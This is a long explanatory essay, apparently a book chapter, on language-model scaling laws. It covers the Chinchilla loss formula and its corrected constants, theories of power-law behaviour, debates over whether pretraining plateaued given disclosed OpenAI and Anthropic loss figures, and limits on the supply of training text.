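*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The second term is the extra error from having limited weights, and the third is the extra error from having limited text. *A* and *B* set the size of these errors, while α and β set how fast they shrink. The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

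Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Dividing 406.4 by 70 billion to the power 0.34 (about 4,870) gives 0.083. Dividing 410.7 by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 (about 2,520) gives 0.163. Adding both results to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

Ten times as many weights would divide the second term by 10^0.34, or 2.2, and ten times as much text would divide the third by 10^0.28, or 1.9. Together, these changes would lower the loss to about 1.81. Compute is about 6*ND*, so they would require a hundred times as much compute. The table continues in the same way.

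| Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 6 × 10^29 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.72 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before. The improvement from each added unit of compute shrinks much faster. Doubling Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by about 0.024. Going from 99 to 100 times its compute, which adds the same amount, would lower it by about 0.0002.

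So diminishing returns are part of the law itself, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out in 2020. The law predicts that a new model can need far more compute for a smaller drop in loss, so such a result doesn't by itself show that scaling has stopped working. A well-trained model whose loss lay clearly above the curve would be evidence of a breakdown.

### A floor for loss and not for ability

*E* is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many continuations are reasonable after "She opened the envelope and found". A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving each correct token a probability of about 14 percent. At the floor of 1.69, that probability would be about 18 percent.

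This improvement is small per token, but it accumulates over a passage. For a typical 100-token text, a model with a loss of 1.81 assigns the actual wording about 200,000 times the probability that Chinchilla does.

The floor is also a poor guide to how intelligent a model could become. Suppose a text states a hard mathematical problem and then gives the correct answer. The answer follows from the problem, so it adds almost nothing to *E*, and the extra error of a model that can't solve the problem counts toward the other two terms. A model at the floor would predict everything that can be predicted from the preceding text, including the results of long calculations, which is something no human can do. But it could still lack skills that hardly affect text prediction, and later training stages such as reinforcement learning can add abilities without lowering this loss.

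The value 1.69 depends on how a model splits text into tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues note of their own constants, so it isn't a constant of the English language. For the same reason, we can't compare losses between models that split text differently.

### When fitted curves mislead

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a chart because they did not have Hoffmann's data, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly and implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla had used 20.

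Rounding β to two decimals explained part of the misfit. The rest came from the program that searched for the best constants, which stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had given it the average error across runs instead of the sum. The same mistake produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These values again support training on about 20 tokens per weight, but they also change the predicted error of larger models.

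| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the weights and text | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's distance above the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The two versions give nearly the same error for Chinchilla but different errors for larger models. With the original constants, a model with 7 trillion weights would reach 1.75, but with the corrected constants no model of any size could get that low. A curve that falls steeply toward a higher floor can look much like one that falls gently toward a lower floor, so the floor, which is the level where the curve flattens out, is one of the least certain things a scaling law provides.

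Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks these laws among the most critical findings in deep learning but warns that fitting them is tricky. The search for the constants can get stuck near a bad starting guess, so Hoffmann's team ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the grid's boundaries and spacing "entirely heuristic". Weng also separates training with scarce text from training with plentiful text. Chinchilla's formula applies to the plentiful case, because it assumes nearly every token is new to the model.

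Forecasts for today's models also reach far beyond the data. The fixed-budget experiments went up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2026 probably use about 300,000 times as much. The trend may already shift within the tested range, since Hoffmann and colleagues got different forecasts when they drew separate lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results.

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues describe curves made of several power laws joined at "breaks", where the slope changes. They found that a few breaks are usually enough and that their curves extrapolate quite accurately. But a formula with enough segments can fit almost any smooth curve, and a break beyond the largest model tested may not show up in the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) therefore treats such extrapolations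 as inherently uncertain and argues against summarising them in a single best curve.

Extrapolating from curves can also lead to undue pessimism. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws contradicted each other beyond roughly 10^12 weights, 10^12 tokens and 10^24 FLOP. One law predicted a lower loss than the other allowed for the amount of text in use. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance around that point, give or take a factor of ten. But the contradiction arose because their recipe added text so slowly. If text grows as fast as Chinchilla's recipe requires, the losses predicted by the two laws fall at almost the same rate, and the contradiction appears only at a much larger scale. Companies have since exceeded 10^24 FLOP by a factor of about a thousand.

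### Why the curve is a power law

A theory explaining the curve would make extrapolating it less uncertain. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for text from two measurable properties of the text.

One is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For two tokens *n* places apart, it falls roughly as *n*^−*b*. A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample of *D* tokens, in which random noise shrinks only as 1/√*D*, and it can't use correlations weaker than that noise. The greatest distance over which the model can use earlier text therefore grows as *D*^(1/(2*b*)).

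The other is how much the extra distance helps. Seeing further back makes the next token more predictable, but by less and less, and the uncertainty that a longer view could still remove falls as *n*^−*g*. Combining the two gives

loss above the floor ∝ *D*^(−*g*/(2*b*))

If *b* were 1, for example, a model would need four times as much text to look back twice as far. With *g* at 0.3, doubling the distance would remove about 19 percent of the remaining avoidable error. Each further fourfold increase in text would remove another 19 percent of what remained, so avoidable error would fall as a power law in the amount of text.

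Cagnetta and colleagues measured *g* as about 0.33 in a collection of simple machine-written stories and 0.27 in Wikipedia articles. They then trained small models on both collections, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. Because the team had not adjusted any constant to make them match, this is much stronger evidence than another good fit would be. But the tests were small, and the theory covers only the error from limited text. It also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the patterns within its reach, which the team expects to be false for shallow networks.

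*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) addresses the error from limited size, starting from an implication of the formula. With the original constants, a model of 70 billion weights could never get its error below 1.77, however much text it read, while the table's model of 7 trillion weights reaches 1.75. The larger model must therefore learn something from the text that the smaller one does not.

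To find out what, they trained simple networks on 32 tasks at once, some far more common than others. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features that most reduce total error, given how often each is useful. A wider network keeps those and adds rarer or more specialised ones. Error would then fall as a power law if the usefulness of successive features does too. For example, if the *k*th most useful feature removes error in proportion to 1/*k*^1.34, a network that keeps the best *N* features has an error roughly proportional to 1/*N*^0.34.

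The small networks could have represented any one of the rare tasks by itself, so lack of room wasn't their only problem. In one experiment the team withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then showed the networks a batch of examples of it. Small networks learned a little from each batch, then lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote it. Large networks had already mastered the common tasks, so training on those barely changed their weights any more, and what they learned of the rare task could build up from one batch to the next.

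Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. A rare task adds little to the average loss, so a model can learn one from scratch while its loss barely changes.

Another possible explanation comes from Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, which attributes part of the loss to interference between features, because networks have to represent many more features than their width can keep separate. That part falls in inverse proportion to the width. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention experiments in which power laws appeared although the data had no power-law structure. If several mechanisms can produce the same curve, a good fit doesn't show which one is responsible, and they may stop working at different scales.

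The exponent also depends on the network's design. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made models deeper partway through training instead of giving them their full depth from the start (*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*). An ordinary model needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25. Most improvements save the same share of compute at every scale, but this one saves a growing share, so returns diminish more slowly. The projection is a long extrapolation, though a model trained with eight times the compute of any in the fit matched the predicted curve. There is a rough parallel in brains, where primates need much less extra volume than rodents to double their cortical neurons.

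Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the compute in these laws is an abstract amount of work. The practical burden also depends on how efficiently engineers can carry out that work, and their efficiency keeps improving.

### A proof about reliability

The clearest claim of a hard ceiling comes from Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

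*R** = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of it that the prompt removes. If there are eight equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A prompt that rules out six of them leaves 1 bit, so it removes 2 of the 3 bits and *R** is two-thirds. No model of any size or design can exceed this ceiling, because a model gets information about this particular answer only from the prompt, and processing a prompt cannot add information that the prompt lacks.

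How much this matters depends on the task. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, *R** is 1, so the theorem rules nothing out. For factual questions and vaguely specified programs, *R** is lower, but documents, search results or a clarifying answer from the user can in principle raise it to 1. The only gap Majumdar finds that no amount of context can close is in tasks where the right output depends partly on taste, such as creative writing.

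The ceiling is set by the information in the prompt, not by the model's intelligence, so a human expert with the same prompt would face the same ceiling. An *R** of 1 doesn't mean that a task is feasible, because the theorem doesn't account for how hard it is to find the answer. For example, the statement of an unsolved conjecture determines whether the conjecture is true, even though no one has yet found out.

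Majumdar's result about long outputs needs stronger assumptions, mainly that errors add up and that later tokens never repair earlier ones. If every token has at least a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the output, a 1,000-token answer has at most a 37 percent chance of avoiding such an error, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1 percent chance. But a model that runs its own code and fixes what fails is repairing earlier errors, and Majumdar also proves that a checker that corrects mistakes along the way slows the decline.

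Majumdar also derives a scaling law, in which only the larger of the two avoidable errors counts, rather than their sum. Extra text therefore does not help a model that is too small to use it. The derivation assumes that the patterns shared across training tasks weaken as a power law, and that their usefulness for prediction does too. It shows how power laws in the data could produce a power law in the loss, but does not prove that real text keeps following them at scales nobody has reached.

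### How the curve differs from a breeder's

In the breeding example, the first few generations each gained about ten points, and the gains shrank only as the variation ran out. With language models, by contrast, each added unit of compute reduces prediction error by less than the one before, starting with the smallest models.

Further along, the gains on both curves shrink and add up to a finite total. In Robertson's formula, each generation brings a fixed fraction of the previous generation's gain. In the Chinchilla table, each hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss by about half as much as the previous increase did. But each generation costs a breeder about the same, while each hundredfold increase costs a company a hundred times more than the one before.

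The totals are also finite for different reasons. A herd can run out of useful variation while its animals are still far below the best that biology would allow. The loss stops falling at *E* because nothing predictable is left in the text. Until then, a model doesn't use up a fixed stock, since its builders can keep adding weights and new text. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of an end to the improvement in the range they measured, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw only a slight bend. A shortage of new text would be the closest equivalent to a herd's lost variation. *D* would then stop growing, and adding weights could reduce only the error from limited size.

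## Whether gains from pretraining have levelled off

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the gains from pretraining were shrinking. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported that Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that spring, said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media that "there is no wall".

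In the argument that followed, people conflated two claims. One was that the loss was no longer falling as the scaling laws predict, which would mean the laws had broken down. The other was that the loss was still falling as predicted, but the models were less useful than their makers had hoped. Outsiders could not tell which was true because the companies kept their models' losses secret.

In his NeurIPS talk that December, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that chips keep improving but the supply of text is limited, because there is only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. His forecast that data will run short is compatible with every extra token still helping.

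OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's and found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service that summer. Many people took GPT-4.5 as evidence that pretraining had hit a wall, because ten times the compute had brought an improvement they could barely notice.

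### OpenAI's losses since 2022

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which disclosed the previously secret losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He wanted AI developers to agree on common limits based partly on this measure. He admitted that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

All the models had to predict the same pieces of OpenAI's own program code, which the company had kept out of their training data. The loss is measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so two products built on the same pretrained model share one figure. The values below appear in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

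| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
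| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 |

These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which comes from different text split into different tokens. On this test, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to a choice among 2.1. GPT-6.2 Astra assigns a typical 100-token stretch of this code about 330,000 times the probability that GPT-5.2 does.

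The people who saw a plateau in 2024 were seeing a real slowdown. The loss fell by only 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then by 0.127 over the next 11 months.

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis leaves out the internal model and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

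The ratio also depends on what the first line covers. It includes both the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, 0.073 in one year, and the long flat stretch that followed. The pace of 2026 is about 15 times that of the flat stretch but only about twice that of 2022, so part of the apparent acceleration is a return to a pace OpenAI had reached before.

GPT-4.5 looks different in this table from how it looked to its users. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, a larger drop than OpenAI's ordinary releases achieved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and no later model had a lower loss for a year. So the larger run did lower the loss. The models after it went back up to 0.902, probably because OpenAI returned to smaller models that were cheaper to run and put its effort into reinforcement learning.

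Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, reads the figures this way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Throughout the previous year, he had said that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, so reinforcement learning got the attention.

### Anthropic's losses

On 4 December Anthropic responded with its own curve. Jared Kaplan, who was lead author on OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), mainly to argue that they are a poor basis for limits. The table gives the values that 机器之心 read from the charts.

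| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| Late 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| August 2026 | Internal model | 0.238 |
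| September 2026 | Internal model | 0.231 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, because each company tests on its own data and reports the result in its own units. Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but the choice of unit alone can make a difference that large. If a model's errors on a piece of code add up to 760, and the code has 1,000 tokens and 3,500 characters, the loss is 0.76 per token or 0.22 per character.

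Like OpenAI, Anthropic had a flat stretch, with three models in a row at 0.279, and its loss also fell faster in 2026. But the change was much milder. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. The rate roughly doubled, even counting unreleased models, while METR found a sevenfold change at OpenAI without counting them. These ratios don't depend on the unit of measurement, so they can be compared fairly, unlike the figures 0.237 and 0.761. The comparison suggests that most of the change in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 was not shared by the whole industry.

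### Did AI speed up the research?

One explanation for the acceleration is that AI models had begun to help design their successors. If so, each model could continue to help produce a better one, and the flat years would be a poor guide to future progress.

The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR had deep access and concluded that the company's progress between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), whose author works at METR but not on that investigation, reports METR's finding that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Most of the evidence for this is secret. METR gave a wide range for the speed-up, from 30 percent to a tripling, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026). Its public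 figure comes from a capability index, a single score computed from many tests, so it covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

More direct testimony about OpenAI's loss points the other way. According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki wrote in a footnote that most of the acceleration in 2026 came from long-running research and investment in computing, and only part from automation. OpenAI had also asked its pretraining staff where their important ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, every idea they named had come from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and that Codex had supplied important insights.

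The loss fell by 0.127 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.105 of that drop had already happened by GPT-6 Astra. So AI's ideas can account for little of the drop so far, though AI may have helped with routine work such as writing code and running experiments.

Cotra's own model of research gives another reason to doubt that AI help was the main cause. It assumes that new methods depend equally on researchers' work and on compute for experiments:

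speed of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute stays the same, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, so a sevenfold acceleration would take 49 times the labour. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. The model is crude, and OpenAI's experiments surely had more compute in 2026 than before, but AI help alone would have to be implausibly large to produce the break that METR measured.

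Even Anthropic's doubling has a rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025 and looks much the same, so it may be the same one-time gain arriving later. This is a good objection to reading the index as proof of AI help, but it can't explain the fall in pretraining loss, because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning.

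### Two years of work arriving at once

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's curve. gw thinks OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then succeeded around March 2026 with a pretrained model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. This was close to the date of the break in METR's plot. In gw's account, OpenAI by then also had far more computing power than its models had been using, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which would fit within the five or six months that gw estimates passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

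gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that it is the explanation to beat, and complains that METR should have included it. Some of it rests on industry gossip. But it agrees with Pachocki's footnote, and it explains why the acceleration was so much sharper at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which had no comparable backlog that anyone knows of. "Failed" may be slightly too strong, since GPT-4.5 did reach a lower loss. OpenAI just didn't turn it into a model that it could afford to offer widely.

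A catch-up should slow down once OpenAI has used its stored-up ideas and spare chips, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. So far the loss has not begun to flatten. The internal model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a bigger drop than the 0.022 from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. That is only one model, though, and the acceleration could easily have started with a catch-up and continue because of AI help. The catch-up is the better-supported explanation for the period up to September 2026.

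### Could the measurement be wrong?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but grants that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI says the test set is small.

A small test set makes each figure less certain. But every model predicted the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the figures together. From GPT-4.1 onwards the loss falls eight times in a row, whereas random error would scatter the points up and down.

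Mowshowitz raises a second problem, the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that. The new tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 900. The loss is 0.90 per token over 1,000 tokens but about 0.95 over 950, even though the model predicts the file equally well in both cases.

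So an uncorrected tokenizer change would have made GPT-4o look worse than it was. The trend from 2023 to 2025 would then be less flat than the table shows, and the case for a plateau would be weaker. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again, in the opposite direction.

A critic could object that this test, though not the only one, is narrow, because it consists entirely of code from one company. A developer that puts more code into its training data will do better on such a test without predicting other text any better, and OpenAI was selling coding agents throughout this period. The ECI also sped up much less than the loss fell, as one would expect if the loss exaggerated the progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a different explanation for the mismatch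 from METR's researchers, who suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which affects test scores but not the loss.

Other evidence makes it hard to dismiss the whole curve. Anthropic's loss, on different data, also levelled off and then fell faster. Tests of ability show the flat stretch too. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, notes that the length of task a model could complete rose only from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 9 for GPT-4o, but was 30 to 40 for GPT-4.5. The estimated size of the acceleration may well be off by a factor of two or more, but it is much more certain that pretraining improved faster in 2026 than in the two years before.

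### What a plot against compute would show

Both companies plotted loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. That would answer a different question, because loss can fall over time when a company uses more compute, releases a larger model, or finds better methods or data. Only the first two are scaling in the sense that the sceptics attack.

If the losses of OpenAI's models all lay on one smooth curve against compute, the scaling law would have held throughout, and the flat years would be years in which OpenAI did not train larger models. If the 2026 models lay below the older curve, the improvement would be due to better methods. Only well-trained models above the curve would suggest that gains from pretraining had reached a limit.

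If Karpathy's figure is right, GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute and reached a loss 0.037 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is another 0.115 lower. At the same rate, that drop would take more than a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute. Compute usually grows 4.2-fold a year, which gives about twelvefold over those 21 months. The thousandfold figure is a rough guess from a single pair of models with different tokenizers, so it could be wrong by a lot. But it would have to be about a hundred times too high for extra compute alone to explain the drop.

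Anthropic has said more openly that methods matter most. Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often much less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan adds that better algorithms have driven so much of the progress that training compute is now a poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss is. He thinks a company might stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data.

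Falling losses at the same compute are evidence that pretraining is still improving, but they don't prove that scaling works, because the models have not been scaled up.

### The AI100 judgement

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. In its November 2026 report, the panel judged that scaling is reaching its limits. The panel probably hadn't seen OpenAI's losses, which came out that same month, or Anthropic's, which came out later.

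If the judgement means that pretraining has levelled off, it is hard to defend against these figures. Both companies reached their lowest losses with their newest models, and neither curve is flattening at the end. The claim would have been quite reasonable in late 2025, when OpenAI's ordinary models had barely improved for over two years.

The judgement that gains have levelled off holds up much better if it is about progress from compute alone. Ten times the compute gave GPT-4.5 a modest drop in loss, at a price few customers would pay, and the leading Claude models of 2026 seem to have improved more through better methods than through larger training runs. The scaling laws predicted these diminishing returns from the start, and such returns can make further scaling a bad investment long before it stops working. A shortage of text might also support the judgement, but the losses show only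 that the shortage had not stopped progress by November 2026.

### A plateau that was not a ceiling

Anyone extending the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have expected OpenAI to take about 14 more years to reach 0.761, but it took 11 months. The mistake resembles the one about racehorses, whose winning times over longer distances may have levelled off because breeders had turned to sprinters. OpenAI's loss stayed flat while the company was releasing cheaper models, working on reinforcement learning and struggling with its larger runs. The only sign of this in the table was GPT-4.5, whose loss was already well below the supposed limit.

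The steep line of 2026 deserves the same suspicion. OpenAI's code must have an irreducible loss of its own, but nobody has published an estimate. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70 and to show new abilities there, but METR's straight line would pass through zero in autumn 2031. The fall in loss has to slow before then, and it could slow much sooner if the companies run short of things to scale.

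## The supply of data and the other things that can be scaled

Pretraining could run out of text much as a herd runs out of genetic variation.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when a single training run would need all the useful text that people have put on the public web. They first expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they moved the date later, partly because other researchers had shown that models can learn as much from well-filtered web pages as from hand-picked collections.

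They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives a middle estimate of 510 trillion and a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of this is good enough to train on, but a model can usefully train on that part several times. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

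The largest training sets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 58 trillion in 2026 and about 330 trillion in 2028. The revised forecast is therefore that the stock of text will run out in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is below Epoch's estimate of the compute that power supplies will allow in 2030, so text would run short before electricity did.

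The date depends heavily on how much text a company gives each model. Many companies train a smaller model on far more text than Chinchilla's recipe recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With *r* tokens per weight, a run of *C* FLOP needs √(*rC*/6) tokens. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the rough estimate for the largest in 2026, that gives:

| Tokens per weight | Text needed |
|---|---|
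| 20 (Chinchilla's ratio) | 58 trillion tokens |
| 100 | 130 trillion tokens |
| 2,000 | 580 trillion tokens |

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that leading models use up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio, as in the last row. Depending on their ratio, the largest runs of 2026 may need only a seventh of the useful public text, or more than all of it. Companies keep the ratio secret, so outsiders can't tell which. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models' losses were still falling in November 2026, so the companies had either not reached the data limit or found a way around it.

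Closed platforms and private messages hold a few quadrillion more tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues expect them to delay the data shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on them would be a grave breach of privacy. Paying people to write is impractical on this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

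AI models can write text far more cheaply than people can. But models trained repeatedly on the output of other models tend to produce increasingly uniform text, much as inbreeding makes a herd more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Training on model-written text works best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output and discard mistakes.

Even a permanent shortage of text might raise the loss only slightly. With 400 trillion tokens, the error from limited text is about 0.03 under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with the original constants, and 0.01 with the corrected ones. Larger models could still remove almost all the error from limited model size, bringing the loss very close to its floor. The small error that remains could still matter, because rare and difficult skills may account for much of it.

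### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repetition is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models, many of them on several passes through the same text. In their fitted formula, reading *U* tokens *k* times is worth as much as reading this many new tokens once:

*U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(*k* − 1)/15.4))]

| Passes through the text | Worth, in passes through new text |
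|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training a model on the same text four times is almost as good as training it on four times as much text, but going from 16 passes to 40 is worth less than five passes over new text. The model learns about 6 percent less from each pass than from the one before. Robertson's limit on selection follows the same arithmetic, and a herd with an effective size of about 8 would lose its genetic variation at the same rate per generation. The total gain from repetition is therefore strictly limited, though a company can raise the limit by finding more text.

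The formula also shows how much learning a company loses by training repeatedly on only its best text. Ten passes over the best tenth give 7.8 passes' worth of learning instead of ten, and better quality could easily make up for that. With 40 passes over the best fortieth, the company loses more than 60 percent. Patel and Han cite experiments from May 2026 in which dozens of passes over strictly filtered text gave worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality.

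### Better text or better models?

Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, and Han also tested how much of the progress in pretraining came from text and how much from model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text collection and one published model recipe, which covers the network's design and the training procedure. They then trained small models with different combinations of text and recipe, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss can't be used to compare models trained on different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

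Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved the scores as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and switching to the newer recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they equaled the gain from about 44 times the compute, or 1.9 times more each year.

The gain from text seems to have come from choosing better text rather than using more. A run of this size needs about 6 billion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, and the 2019 collection of web pages popular on Reddit already had about 9 billion. Newer collections draw on the whole web and use trained filters to predict which pages will improve a model. If those filters favour pages that resemble test questions, some of the twelvefold gain may reflect better preparation for tests.

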